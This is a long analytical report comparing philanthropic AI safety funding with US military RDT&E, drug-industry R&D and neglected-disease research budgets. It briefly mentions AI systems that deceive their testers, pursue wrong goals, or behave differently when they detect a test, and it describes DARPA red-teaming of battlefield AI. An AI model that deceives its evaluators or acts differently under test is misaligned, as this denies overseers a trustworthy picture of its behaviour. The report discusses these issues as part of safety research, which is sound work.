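Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is 14 times what US agencies spent on AI contracts and grants in the 12 years to 2024. Most of this investment has no charitable purpose, but some of it pays for useful products that customers will buy. For example, a drug company can sell a new treatment for a common disease in rich countries, and a chatbot developer can charge hospitals for access.

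Investors are also funding work that governments once led. The US national laboratories pioneered automated laboratories for discovering new materials, and IFP notes that start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised large sums to develop them. IFP advises the Department of Energy to let industry lead where it can, and to concentrate on basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid.

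Companies have much less reason to develop treatments for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, such as sleeping sickness, because few patients or health services there could pay enough to cover the cost. AI may make it cheaper to find a promising molecule, but someone still has to pay for the trials, and the number of paying customers stays the same.

Rare childhood cancers are a similar case, since each of the hundreds of subtypes affects few patients. New uses for old drugs are another, because once a patent has expired, a company that pays for a trial may see its competitors sell the same pill. Genesis includes projects on both.

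Shared data is also hard to sell for its full value to society. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system whose creators shared a Nobel Prize. NSF hopes for similar benefits from its $100 million call for new AI datasets.

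Other public awards fund work closer to what a company might have paid for itself. One of the October awards went to a project led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, to build a detailed simulation of its demonstration reactor. If the company would have paid for the simulation anyway, the award mostly frees its money for other things, and the public gets less than the grant's full value in extra research.

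### Whether AI-enabled drugs do better in trials

Drug development is one of the few areas where one can check whether spending on AI yields benefits, because clinical trials record successes and failures. IQVIA, a health data company, compared small biotechnology companies' drug programmes that used AI with similar ones that did not. Over the latest three-year period, 75% of the programmes that used AI succeeded in Phase I, the first tests in people, which mainly check safety. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, calls this a substantial advantage over the comparison group.

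In Phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, AI-enabled programmes did about as well as the others. This is encouraging, because if AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. As an illustration, if 60% of ordinary programmes passed Phase I and 30% of both groups then passed Phase II, 22 or 23 of every 100 AI-enabled programmes would reach Phase III, compared with 18 of every 100 others.

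IQVIA included only programmes in which it could verify the use of AI, so the AI label is more reliable but the sample is small. Too few of the drugs have been through Phase III, the large trials that usually decide approval, for a meaningful comparison. Companies that use AI may also differ from their peers in other ways that could affect the results, such as the quality of their scientists.

The choice of targets could also explain part of the advantage. In the largest group of programmes, companies used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known biological target. Fewer used it to find a new target. If the comparison group included more drugs aimed at unproven targets, it would probably have had more failures even if AI made no difference.

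Industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025, and development times matched their longest of the past decade. Roland attributes the delays to longer trials, partly because of slow enrolment, and to longer gaps between trials. Designing better molecules does little to shorten either. The result also comes from commercial drug developers, so it is weak evidence about public projects such as Genesis, which made its first research awards only in July 2026.

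## What defence research budgets contain

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks arms and military budgets. Research is a small part of this total, which also covers soldiers' pay, bases, finished weapons and military aid, counted as spending by the donor. American spending fell by 7.5% that year, to $954 billion, mainly because the government gave much less military aid to other countries.

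The US RDT&E budget of $143.3 billion equalled about 15% of that $954 billion, though the share is approximate because the two figures follow different accounting rules. Even the RDT&E budget pays for a good deal that few scientists would call research, and the 2027 request would add much more of it.

### The stages of RDT&E

Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) funding covers a weapon from early science to upgrades in service. The Department of War funds laser weapons, for example, at several of these stages. For 2027 it requested $50.4 million for applied research on high-energy lasers (category 6.2), $201.1 million for advanced technology development, in which engineers build and test components (6.3), and $44.5 million for prototypes (6.4). These sums cover only joint programmes, since the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own research budgets.

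Basic research (6.1) comes first and includes the Army's university research programme. A laser that did well in the earlier stages would move on to 6.5, where engineers prepare a complete system for production. Category 6.6 pays for test ranges and management, 6.7 for improvements to weapons already in service, such as the F-35 fighter, and 6.8 for some software.

| Stage | 2025 actual ($ billion) | 2026 total ($ billion) | 2027 request ($ billion) |
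|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 Applied research | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | 9.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| 6.4 Prototypes | 35.7 | 42.4 | 103.8 |
| 6.5 System development | 23.9 | 36.5 | 48.3 |
| 6.6 Management support | 12.7 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| 6.7 Upgrades to existing systems | 51.4 | 69.0 | 132.8 |
| 6.8 Software pilot programmes | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
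| Golden Dome fund | 0.03 | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Total | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |

The 2026 column combines $144.9 billion from the annual appropriations act with $65.5 billion that the department plans to use from the 2025 budget law. Golden Dome, the missile shield, has its own fund, and the department does not divide most of it by stage.

Some military research falls outside RDT&E. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, also counts the pay of some research support staff and medical research that the Pentagon funds from other accounts.

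### From $343.7 billion to $25.7 billion

The 2027 request for RDT&E is 63% larger than the 2026 total. It includes $124.9 billion in mandatory funding, with $17.1 billion for the Golden Dome fund and $107.8 billion for the ordinary RDT&E accounts, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

Two items make up 87% of the $107.8 billion: $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and $40.6 billion for American industry. The industry money is hardly for research. About $24.3 billion of it would expand the supply of critical minerals, including rare earths. The remaining $16.3 billion would help other suppliers, such as makers of solid rocket motor parts, and pay for training workers.

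Most of this money would fail the OECD's test for R&D, because opening a mine or adding a production line rarely creates new knowledge. The department nevertheless puts all of it in category 6.7, alongside upgrades to the F-35. The same budget line received $975 million in 2025. The purchases may still be sensible for a country that depends on foreign minerals.

Smaller items raise similar doubts. The Navy wants $1.85 billion of RDT&E money to study ways to attract more shipbuilding capacity to American yards. Another item, $800 million to bring more suppliers into a military satellite network, has "procurement" in its title.

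The table below divides the whole request so that each dollar appears once.

| Part of the 2027 request | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them (mandatory) | 53.6 |
| Industrial supply and critical minerals (mandatory) | 40.6 |
| Golden Dome fund | 17.5 |
| Other upgrades to existing systems | 92.1 |
| Other prototypes | 50.2 |
| System development | 48.3 |
| Management support | 13.6 |
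| Software pilot programmes | 2.0 |
| Science and technology (6.1 to 6.3) | 25.7 |
| Total, before rounding | 343.7 |

The science and technology budget is the closest match to what most people mean by research. It is $25.7 billion, or 7.5% of the request, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports the same amount. The equivalent figure in 2025 was $18.7 billion, or 13% of RDT&E.

The science and technology budget would fall by 8% in 2027, from the 2026 total of $27.8 billion. However, $6.2 billion of the 2026 total came from the 2025 budget law, and almost none of the 2027 money depends on such a law. Yearly appropriations alone would rise from $21.6 billion to $25.2 billion.

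Compared with the 2026 appropriations act, the administration's budget request would increase funding only for advanced technology development, the latest of the three stages. That stage would gain $4.8 billion, more than half of it through a single budget line for testing technology. Basic research would lose $207 million and applied research $1.07 billion, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The Army's applied research would shrink by 40%.

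Army funding for electronic warfare would shift in the same way, with basic research falling from $94.9 million to $64.0 million and advanced technology development rising from $85.9 million to $156.3 million. That might bring equipment to soldiers sooner, but it would leave less money for the early research that later equipment depends on.

### What Congress had approved

Congress handles defence spending through two yearly acts. The authorisation act sets policy and recommends amounts, and the appropriations act provides the money. The appropriations act for 2026 became law on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026).

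The House of Representatives passed an authorisation bill for 2027 on 22 July. By then, committees had approved a Senate version and a House appropriations bill. Neither the authorisation act nor the appropriations act had become law by 3 September, the date of the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), so 2026 is the last year with a confirmed enacted budget.

These bills cover the ordinary part of the request. All three would give the Pentagon's drone programme the $1.0 billion requested in that part, but the other $53.6 billion would need a separate law. The Senate committee also wanted to restrict some of the programme's money until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress had already demanded.

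Some members of Congress dislike the arrangement. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials in April that he would put their priorities in the regular budget or in a supplemental request. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had used mandatory funding partly to fund one-time increases and partly to gain more freedom over when to commit the money. If Hurst is right, the 2027 total is a poor guide to normal annual US spending on RDT&E, even if Congress approves all of it.

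### How much of the AI and drone money is research

The Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion for drones as a multi-year investment and classes all of it as prototype work (category 6.4), but its own breakdown suggests that not all of it is. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the department's short descriptions.

| Purpose | $ billion | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones | 16.9 | Purchases |
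| Defences against drones | 14.4 | Mostly equipment for more than 250 sites |
| Supplying drone forces | 13.5 | Mostly leased sites, containers and transport, with some design work |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 | Mostly development and testing |
| Preparing people to use drones | 4.3 | Mostly staff and exercises |

The software is the clearest case of R&D. It includes systems that let a commander state an aim and leave the drones to work out how to achieve it. The department plans to develop and test these systems in parallel. Research makes up 8% of the drone money if only the software counts, and 69% if everything except the purchase of drones counts, but the higher figure treats leases and training exercises as research. The true share is probably much closer to 8%.

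By contrast, none of the $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure" is in RDT&E. Of that total, $33.7 billion is for procurement and $12.3 billion is for operations and maintenance. The department wants to replace scattered groups of AI chips with shared data centres in the United States and near military headquarters abroad, and with small computing units that can be moved in containers.

Researchers may use some of these machines. The plan includes a central facility for training models, and part of that work could be experimental. But the department has not published what share of the $46 billion is for research, so a count of military AI research spending should leave the full amount out and note that it could support research later.

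The Congressional Research Service lists only $29.5 billion for what it calls the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". This matches the Office of the Secretary's procurement line, one of two in the Pentagon's plan. The other is $4.2 billion for the Defense Information Systems Agency. The Service does not explain why it leaves this out, though it warns that its totals may omit some mandatory funding. The plan's $12.3 billion for operations is missing because the Service's review covers only procurement and research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E).

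Press figures can be larger. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI, but this total includes joint command and control systems on top of the $46 billion.

Two smaller AI items do count as RDT&E. The Pentagon requested $500 million for projects that would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance, and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret. The $500 million would mostly pay for making AI more useful to the military, so it is closer to capability research or ordinary software development than to AI safety research.

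### Defence research in other countries

In OECD countries, government R&D budgets fell by 4.1% in 2024 after inflation, while defence R&D grew by 1.2% (OECD, 2026). Defence therefore took a larger share, mostly because other budgets shrank. Support for energy and environmental research, for example, fell by 8.0%.

Defence R&D budgets grew by 75% over a decade, nearly twice as fast as R&D spending overall (OECD, 2025). In 2023 alone they rose by 16.1%, to $107.7 billion, while government budgets for health research fell to $87.8 billion (OECD, 2025, separate release). Both sums are adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries.

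Only nine members had reported comparable government R&D budgets for 2025 by March 2026. Their combined budgets fell by more than 5%, and the US budget fell by 7.9%. These totals include both defence and civilian R&D, so they do not show whether the shift towards defence continued.

The OECD's figure for all its members in 2023 is smaller than American RDT&E in 2025. Much of the difference arises because official US statistics, including those of NCSES, leave out categories 6.7 and 6.8. Without these categories, the 2025 figure falls to $91.0 billion.

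That rule would work less well for the 2027 request. It would remove the minerals, which are in 6.7, but anyone who applied it mechanically would still count $16.9 billion of drone purchases in 6.4 as R&D.

Less information is available about Europe. European Union members increased their defence R&D budgets by 11.5% in 2024, and Japan increased its budget by 17.9%, but the OECD's release gives no sums for either. SIPRI puts all European military spending at $864 billion in 2025, up 14%, but this includes Russia and Ukraine and does not separate research. Applying the American share of 15% to this total would be unreliable, because countries differ in how much they develop themselves and how much they buy from abroad.

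China's military R&D spending is even harder to determine. SIPRI estimates that China's total military spending was $336 billion in 2025, but does not say how much went to research. As an illustration, a 5% share would be about $17 billion, and a share equal to the American one would be about $50 billion.

The choice of exchange rate adds to the uncertainty about Chinese military R&D. For R&D, the OECD prefers to count four yuan spent in China as equal to one dollar spent in the United States, based on how much research each buys. The market rate it cites is six yuan to the dollar, so switching to the OECD's preferred rate would raise any dollar estimate made at the market rate by half.

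### What secrecy hides

The United States publishes the total cost of its secret RDT&E programmes but not their purpose. They received $35.3 billion in 2025, a quarter of all RDT&E, and the administration requested $58.7 billion for 2027. The budget also assigns these programmes to stages of research and development. For instance, $8.9 billion of the 2027 request is in a single line for upgrades to systems used across the armed forces.

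Readers can therefore include secret work in a total for defence research, but they cannot tell how much of it concerns AI, or whether any AI work is meant to make systems safer or more capable. The $58.7 billion also understates how much is hidden, because some programmes with public names, including AI-enabled deterrence, have almost no public description.

Other countries reveal less. SIPRI estimates that about 79% of Russia's national defence budget in 2025 was classified, up from 73% the year before. Outsiders can estimate how much Russia spends on its armed forces, but they have little basis for separating research spending from the cost of the war in Ukraine.

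### Military research on reliable AI

Some of the work in these budgets is both defence and AI safety research. The best-known sponsor of this work is DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious early-stage technology. Its budget was $4.41 billion in 2025 and $4.79 billion in 2026, and it requested $5.04 billion for 2027. Nearly all of that money is in the science and technology budget.

One DARPA programme, SABER, looks for weaknesses in AI that soldiers might use in battle. DARPA invited proposals in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Several teams form an AI "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its flaws before an enemy does. Another team supplies details of the uncrewed ground vehicles and aircraft for the exercises, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness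 (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The defence company BAE Systems won a SABER contract in February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).

A second programme, CLARA, aims to build AI systems whose behaviour people can check. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans, based on automated logical proofs". CLARA would combine machine learning with expert-vetted logical rules, so that a computer can prove that certain conclusions follow.

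Suppose a drone must never enter the airspace over a hospital. Engineers would write this as a formal rule, and software would try to prove that no decision by the drone's controller can break it. A successful proof covers every case in the model, including those no one thought to test. It cannot show that the drone's map has the hospital in the right place, or that the engineers chose the right rules.

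Whether such work is AI safety research depends on its purpose, and military programmes often aim to make systems both safer and more effective. A drone that is harder to fool is less likely to attack the wrong target, but it is also a better weapon. Commanders who trust it more may use it more often, which could increase the total harm even if each mission became safer.

SABER also mainly addresses enemies who tamper with a system, while many AI safety researchers worry more about a system that pursues the wrong goals without any outside attack, or that deceives the people testing it. Methods for finding hidden flaws could help with both problems, but only if civilian researchers can learn about them. The military has good reasons to keep weaknesses in its own equipment secret.

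A workable rule is to count research on general methods in both fields and the testing of a particular weapon only as defence. CLARA would then belong to both. In SABER, inventing a new way to attack AI systems would count as AI safety research, but an exercise against one model of drone would not. Any total that combines the two fields should include the shared work only once.

Applying the rule would require budgets for individual programmes, but neither SABER nor CLARA has its own line in the RDT&E budget. DARPA's budget has also become harder to search. In 2025 it included $353 million for applied research on information and communications technology, but since 2026 the agency has grouped its applied research under broad headings such as "Warfighting Performance".

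For 2026, the Army had three budget lines with AI in their titles, worth $17.0 million for basic research, $13.7 million for applied research and $37.5 million for advanced technology. The titles do not separate work on reliability from work on capability. All three lines are empty in the 2027 request, and the Army may have ended the work or moved it to other programmes.

Each 1% of DARPA's 2025 budget that went to general work on reliable AI would add $44 million to the roughly $640 million documented for AI safety that year. If the share were 5%, to take an illustrative figure, moving that money from the defence science and technology total to the AI safety total would reduce the first by about 1% and raise the second by about a third.

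## What drug research costs and who pays for it

Governments pay for the research in defence budgets, but companies pay for most drug research and recover the cost by selling the drugs that succeed. The drug industry's research budget therefore depends on its sales income as well as on how badly people need new medicines. AI safety researchers mostly have no comparable product to sell.

### Company spending

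The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* gives the broadest total for private spending, based on the accounts of the 2,000 companies with the largest R&D budgets. These companies spent about $1,560 billion (€1,446 billion, at $1.08 to the euro) on R&D in 2024. Health companies accounted for 19.9% of that, or about $310 billion (€287 billion).

"Health" here includes makers of medical equipment and companies that run hospitals, so $310 billion overstates spending on drug research. The scoreboard also leaves out any company that spent less than about $72 million (€67 million) on R&D, which excludes many small biotechnology firms. But the 2,000 companies it covers account for over 90% of business-funded R&D in all industries, so leaving out the smaller firms affects the figure less than including hospital companies and equipment makers does.

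Two reports from industry trade associations give narrower figures, for medicines alone. The 50 largest drug companies spent $167 billion in 2022, according to *Enabling innovation*, from the international association IFPMA. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), from the European association EFPIA, gives 2024 spending for four places, converted below at that year's average exchange rates.

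| Place | Local currency | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | | 75.9 |
| Europe | €56.3 billion | 60.9 |
| China | 114.6 billion yuan | 15.9 |
| Japan | ¥1.66 trillion | 11.0 |
| Total | | 163.7 |

The two totals match closely partly by luck, because they cover different years and different companies. The second total leaves out the rest of the world, and its American figure comes from a trade association that surveys only its members. About $165 billion a year is a reasonable working figure for company spending on drug research, and is more likely to be too low than too high.

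### Public money

The largest public funder is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had a budget of $47.0 billion in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *Congress Passes FY2026 Spending Bill, Rejects Proposed 40% NIH Cut* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress enacted $48.7 billion for 2026, an increase of $415 million. Adding that increase to the 2025 budget gives only $47.4 billion, so the higher figure probably includes ARPA-H, a separate health research agency that Congress funds through the NIH's account.

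Sekar and Angert (2026) calculate in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* that the NIH's 2026 budget is 10.3% below its 2003 peak after adjusting for inflation. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health bill on 16 November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

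The NIH committed its whole budget in both 2025 and 2026 but made fewer grants. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the association of American medical schools (AAMC), counts about 64,000 grants in 2024 and 56,600 in 2026. One likely reason is that the agency paid for more projects in full at the start. It committed $2.1 billion to new research projects this way in 2025, up from $964 million the year before. As with multi-year AI safety grants, the money committed in a year can differ a good deal from the cost of the research done that year.

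Much of the NIH's money pays for basic biology, which may lead to a drug decades later or never. Adding the NIH's budget to the companies' $165 billion gives about $212 billion for drug research and the medical science behind it. The American part of this sum should include little double counting, because the industry survey covers only research that companies finance themselves.

### How sales pay for research

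A drug patent lasts 20 years, during which nobody else may sell the drug without permission. A drug takes an average of 12 to 13 years to reach the market after chemists first make the substance, according to EFPIA. A company that applied for its patent at the start would have seven or eight years of protected sales left. European law can extend the protection by up to five years.

Approval rules also protect the original company from competition. For a fixed period, a competitor cannot use that company's trial results to get its own copy approved, so it must wait or run new trials. The same rules prevent any company from selling a new drug until a regulator has reviewed the evidence, so a company must run trials before it can earn anything from sales.

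PhRMA (2026), the American drug industry's trade association, cites an estimate that the expiry of this exclusivity cut spending on medicines by $75.3 billion over five years. That saving gives a rough idea of how much extra buyers had been paying while the protection lasted.

Those buyers include taxpayers and members of public insurance schemes. In Europe, public health insurers paid about $203 billion (€188 billion) in 2024 for medicines used outside hospitals, equal to 62% of the European market's value at factory prices. The insurers' payments probably include pharmacists' and wholesalers' margins, so their true share is somewhat lower. American buyers contribute even more to the return on new drugs, accounting for 74.1% of sales of medicines launched between 2020 and 2024. Public bodies therefore pay later for a good part of "private" drug research, if it succeeds.

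Customers will pay for some results of AI safety research. A bank that lets an AI system make payments will pay more for one that doesn't send money to the wrong account, so the developer can recover the cost of making it reliable. The bank has much less reason to pay for research that stops the same model from helping a stranger build a biological weapon, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

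Patents would be an awkward way to fund that second kind of research. If a laboratory patented a good method for detecting dangerous behaviour, it could charge other developers to use it, and those who refused to pay would go on releasing models without it. High prices also keep drugs from people who need them, but an untreated patient rarely puts strangers at risk unless the disease is infectious.

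An approval rule could create a buyer for AI safety research without relying on patents. If developers had to produce evidence of safety before selling a model, they would pay for the necessary research. But they would also have a reason to produce only the cheapest evidence the regulator would accept. Drug regulators can limit this problem because they know roughly what to ask for, such as survival rates and signs of liver damage. AI safety researchers are still working out which measurements would show that a model is safe.

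### The cost of an approved drug

EFPIA puts the average cost of bringing a new drug to market at $3.3 billion (€3.1 billion) in 2022 dollars. This is an inflation-adjusted estimate based on a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who collected data on 106 drugs that ten companies first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. DiMasi's earlier studies gave $594 million in 1991 and $1.4 billion in 2003, also in 2022 dollars.

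The calculation has two main steps:

Cost per approved drug = (average spending per candidate ÷ chance of approval) × allowance for the cost of capital

Dividing the average spending per drug tested by the chance of approval gives the cost of each approved drug, including the failures. In the 2016 study, about one in eight drugs that entered human trials (12%) was eventually approved. If companies spent an average of $100 million on each drug they tested, each approved drug would cost about $800 million. Companies also screen thousands of substances in the laboratory for every drug that succeeds, but most of these fail early and cost far less than drugs that fail late.

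The allowance for capital covers the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. DiMasi and colleagues used a rate of 10.5% a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71, compared with $1.97 at 7%.

Their estimate, in 2013 dollars, was $1.4 billion in cash spending and $1.2 billion in forgone returns (the cost of capital). If the same proportions apply to EFPIA's figure, companies spend about $1.8 billion in cash per approved drug, and the other $1.5 billion is forgone returns.

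Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, pointed out in *The $2.6 Billion Pill* (2015) that the drug companies had supplied their figures in confidence, so outsiders could not check them. He also questioned the large allowance for the cost of capital. Economists generally accept that tying up money for years has a cost, but the right rate is debatable, and a small change in it greatly alters the total over a decade.

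Researchers who used public company accounts reached lower figures. *Research and Development Spending to Bring a Single Cancer Drug to Market and Revenues After Approval* (Prasad and Mailankody, 2017) covers ten companies that had each won approval for their first drug. The median cost was $648 million, or $757 million with a 7% cost of capital. Because all ten companies had succeeded, the sample probably understates the cost of failure. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) studied 63 drugs and found a median of about $1 billion, including the costs of failures and capital.

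Large companies seem to spend more per drug. Deloitte, a consultancy, estimated that the 20 biggest spent $2.23 billion per drug in 2024 and $2.67 billion in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Estimates also differ partly because some use the mean and others the median. A few very expensive programmes raise the mean, which the industry quotes, but barely affect the median.

Cash spending is the right basis for comparing drug research with AI safety, because grant totals don't include the cost of capital. The $554 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025 would pay for a little under a third of one new drug by the industry's method, or most of one by Prasad and Mailankody's.

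### How much of drug research is safety work

People who want more testing of AI models often cite drug trials as an example of an industry spending heavily on safety. The 2021 figures below, from the American drug industry's member survey (PhRMA, 2022), show how companies divide their R&D budgets. EFPIA reproduces the shares for 2024.

| Function | 2021 ($ billion) | 2021 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
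| Work before human trials | 15.1 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Phase I trials | 9.2 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Phase II trials | 11.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Phase III trials | 29.4 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| Approval | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Phase IV, after approval | 13.2 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| Uncategorised | 18.6 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Total | 102.3 | 100 | 100 |

In 2024, 44.6% of spending went to trials before approval and 7.7% to trials and monitoring after approval. The share for work after approval seems to have fallen sharply since 2021, but companies also left much more of their spending uncategorised, so some of the fall may be due to how they reported it.

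Most of the trial money pays for testing safety and effectiveness together. If a company gives a new blood pressure drug to 1,500 people and a placebo to another 1,500, the same clinic visits show whether blood pressure has fallen and whether anyone's liver is failing. Dropping the safety questions would save only the price of some blood tests, because the company would still have to recruit, treat and follow 3,000 people. Any division of the cost between safety and effectiveness is therefore arbitrary.

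The share of spending that goes to safety is better given as a range than as a single figure. Phase I trials mainly check safety, and much of Phase IV is meant to find harms that earlier trials missed. Together they made up 14.7% of spending in 2024. Adding Phases II and III, which have mixed purposes, raises the share to 52.3%. Both figures are approximate, because they leave out toxicity tests on animals and because companies also use Phase IV to look for new uses for a drug. Of the $165 billion that companies spend on medicines each year, the two shares come to about $24 billion and $86 billion.

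The higher figure would be a poor benchmark for AI safety unless the AI total followed the same rule. Some tests of AI models also have two purposes. For example, testing whether a model can find flaws in software measures a skill that customers want and criminals could misuse. If all of Phase III counts as drug safety, an AI company's ordinary tests of what its models can do should count as AI safety, which would raise the AI total considerably. The $24 billion is the fairer figure for drugs if only tests meant mainly to find harm count.

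Even with consistent counting, testing can do less for AI than for drugs. An AI model might behave differently because it detects a test, which a drug cannot do. Harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people taking it, whose doctors can report it, while misuse of an AI model may harm people who have never used it.

Drug trials can miss rare side effects, and tests of AI models can miss rare failures for the same reason. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. That is one reason monitoring continues after approval, when far more people take the drug. Monitoring an AI model after release could also catch rare failures, but it would be little help if the first one were catastrophic.

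### Diseases whose patients cannot pay

AI safety has more in common with research on neglected diseases, such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, than with the rest of the drug industry, because both have few paying customers.

In the late 1990s, doctors still treated sleeping sickness with an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a safer drug had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). Today a single dose of tablets can cure the disease. The drug company Sanofi developed the tablets with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit, and patients might still be waiting for them without outside funding. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the drug in June 2026.

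The world spent $4.17 billion on neglected-disease R&D in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak. The figure comes from the annual G-FINDER survey of funders, reported in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports that funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about $4.1 billion, if the survey has not revised its 2023 figure. This is more than six times the roughly $640 million documented for AI safety in 2025.

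Neglected-disease research and AI safety both depend on a few funders. Impact Global Health found that governments provided 63% of the money for neglected-disease research in 2023, and that the Gates Foundation provided 83% of the philanthropic part. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the philanthropic money that Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025. One large donor can build up a field quickly, but can also shrink it by changing plans. The Gates Foundation cut its grants to non-profit drug developers by nearly a quarter in 2024, and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative cut its research spending by 23% in 2025. Anderson reports that a senior German research official called non-profit drug developers "an amazingly good deal", then warned them that funders could not guarantee their survival.

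Need and high estimated returns have not been enough to attract money. PATH, a global health non-profit, cites an estimate that each dollar of health R&D yields $405 in value to society. The figure is an average that includes benefits projected as far ahead as 2040, and it is promoted by organisations that want more funding, so it is weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve. Even a much lower return would be good value, yet funding fell. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) reports that tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, compared with the $5 billion a year that governments had agreed on as a target. A small budget can therefore reflect a lack of paying customers rather than a lack of worthwhile research, though this alone does not prove that AI safety is underfunded.

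Health funders have two ways to make up for a lack of paying customers. "Push" funding, such as a grant, pays for research whether or not it succeeds. "Pull" funding pays only for results. In an advance market commitment, for example, governments or donors promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. Pull funding moves the risk of failure from the funder to the developer, but both sides must agree beforehand on what counts as success.

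A funder can more easily promise to buy a malaria vaccine than a safe AI model, because a trial can show whether the vaccine prevents malaria. The funder could still promise to buy something narrower, such as a tool that reliably finds hidden behaviours that researchers have planted in test models.

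## The budgets side by side

Philanthropists gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the November 2026 update of Manifund's survey. The August version estimated $554 million. The table below compares this funding with the larger budgets. The budgets cover slightly different years because companies publish their accounts late. Some of the AI money is only planned.

| Budget | $ billion | Year | Status | Scope |
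|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, philanthropy only | 0.57 | 2025 | Grants made | Worldwide, including some advocacy and training |
| AI safety research, all funders | 0.4–1.4 | 2025 | Partly estimated | Adds governments, universities and AI companies |
| Beneficial applications | 1.2 | 2026 | Awards and plans | US civilian agencies' part of the Genesis Mission, and the OpenAI Foundation |
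| US science and technology budget | 18.7 | 2025 | Actual | Early-stage military research |
| US RDT&E | 143.3 | 2025 | Actual | All stages, including upgrades to weapons in service |
| Drug R&D | 165 | 2022–2024 | Industry surveys and accounts | Companies' research on medicines |
| Health-industry R&D | 310 | 2024 | Company accounts | Adds medical equipment and hospital companies |
| R&D by software companies | 389 | 2024 | Company accounts | All their research, not only AI |
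| World military spending | 2,887 | 2025 | Estimated spending | Pay, bases, weapons and military aid as well as research |

The low figure for all funders is smaller than the figure for philanthropy because it includes only half of the grants, the share assumed to pay for research. The software figure comes from the European Commission, which attributes about $389 billion (€360 billion) of R&D to software companies, or 24.9% of the total for the world's 2,000 biggest corporate R&D investors.

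Beneficial AI is the only area here that does not clearly receive more funding than AI safety. Philanthropists expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, about one and a half times the $1.2 billion the table lists for beneficial applications. The safety grants are about half the broader total of $3.6 billion, which includes the whole federal request for AI R&D. Neither total includes companies' own spending, so neither ratio is reliable.

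The $1.2 billion also includes money that may not be paid out in 2026. Manifund cites a September report in Inside Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements for all causes but had paid out just under $200 million. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year is for grant agreements rather than payments.

### Working out the ratios

The $143.3 billion for RDT&E is about 253 times the $0.566 billion in safety grants. Congress had originally enacted $141.2 billion for 2025, according to the Department of War, which is about 250 times the grants. The science and technology budget is about 33 times the grants, health-industry R&D about 550 times, and world military spending about 5,100 times.

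The next table repeats the calculation with wider safety totals and with forecasts for 2026. In the 2026 columns, the defence research rows use 2026 budgets, while the other rows still use figures from the latest year available.

| Compared with | Philanthropy, 2025 ($0.57 billion) | All funders, 2025 ($0.4–1.4 billion) | Philanthropy, 2026 ($1.85 billion) | All funders, 2026 ($1.0–4.8 billion) |
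|---|---|---|---|---|
| US science and technology budget | 33 | 13–47 | 15 | 6–28 |
| US RDT&E without upgrades and software pilots | 160 | 65–230 | 76 | 29–140 |
| US RDT&E | 250 | 100–360 | 110 | 44–210 |
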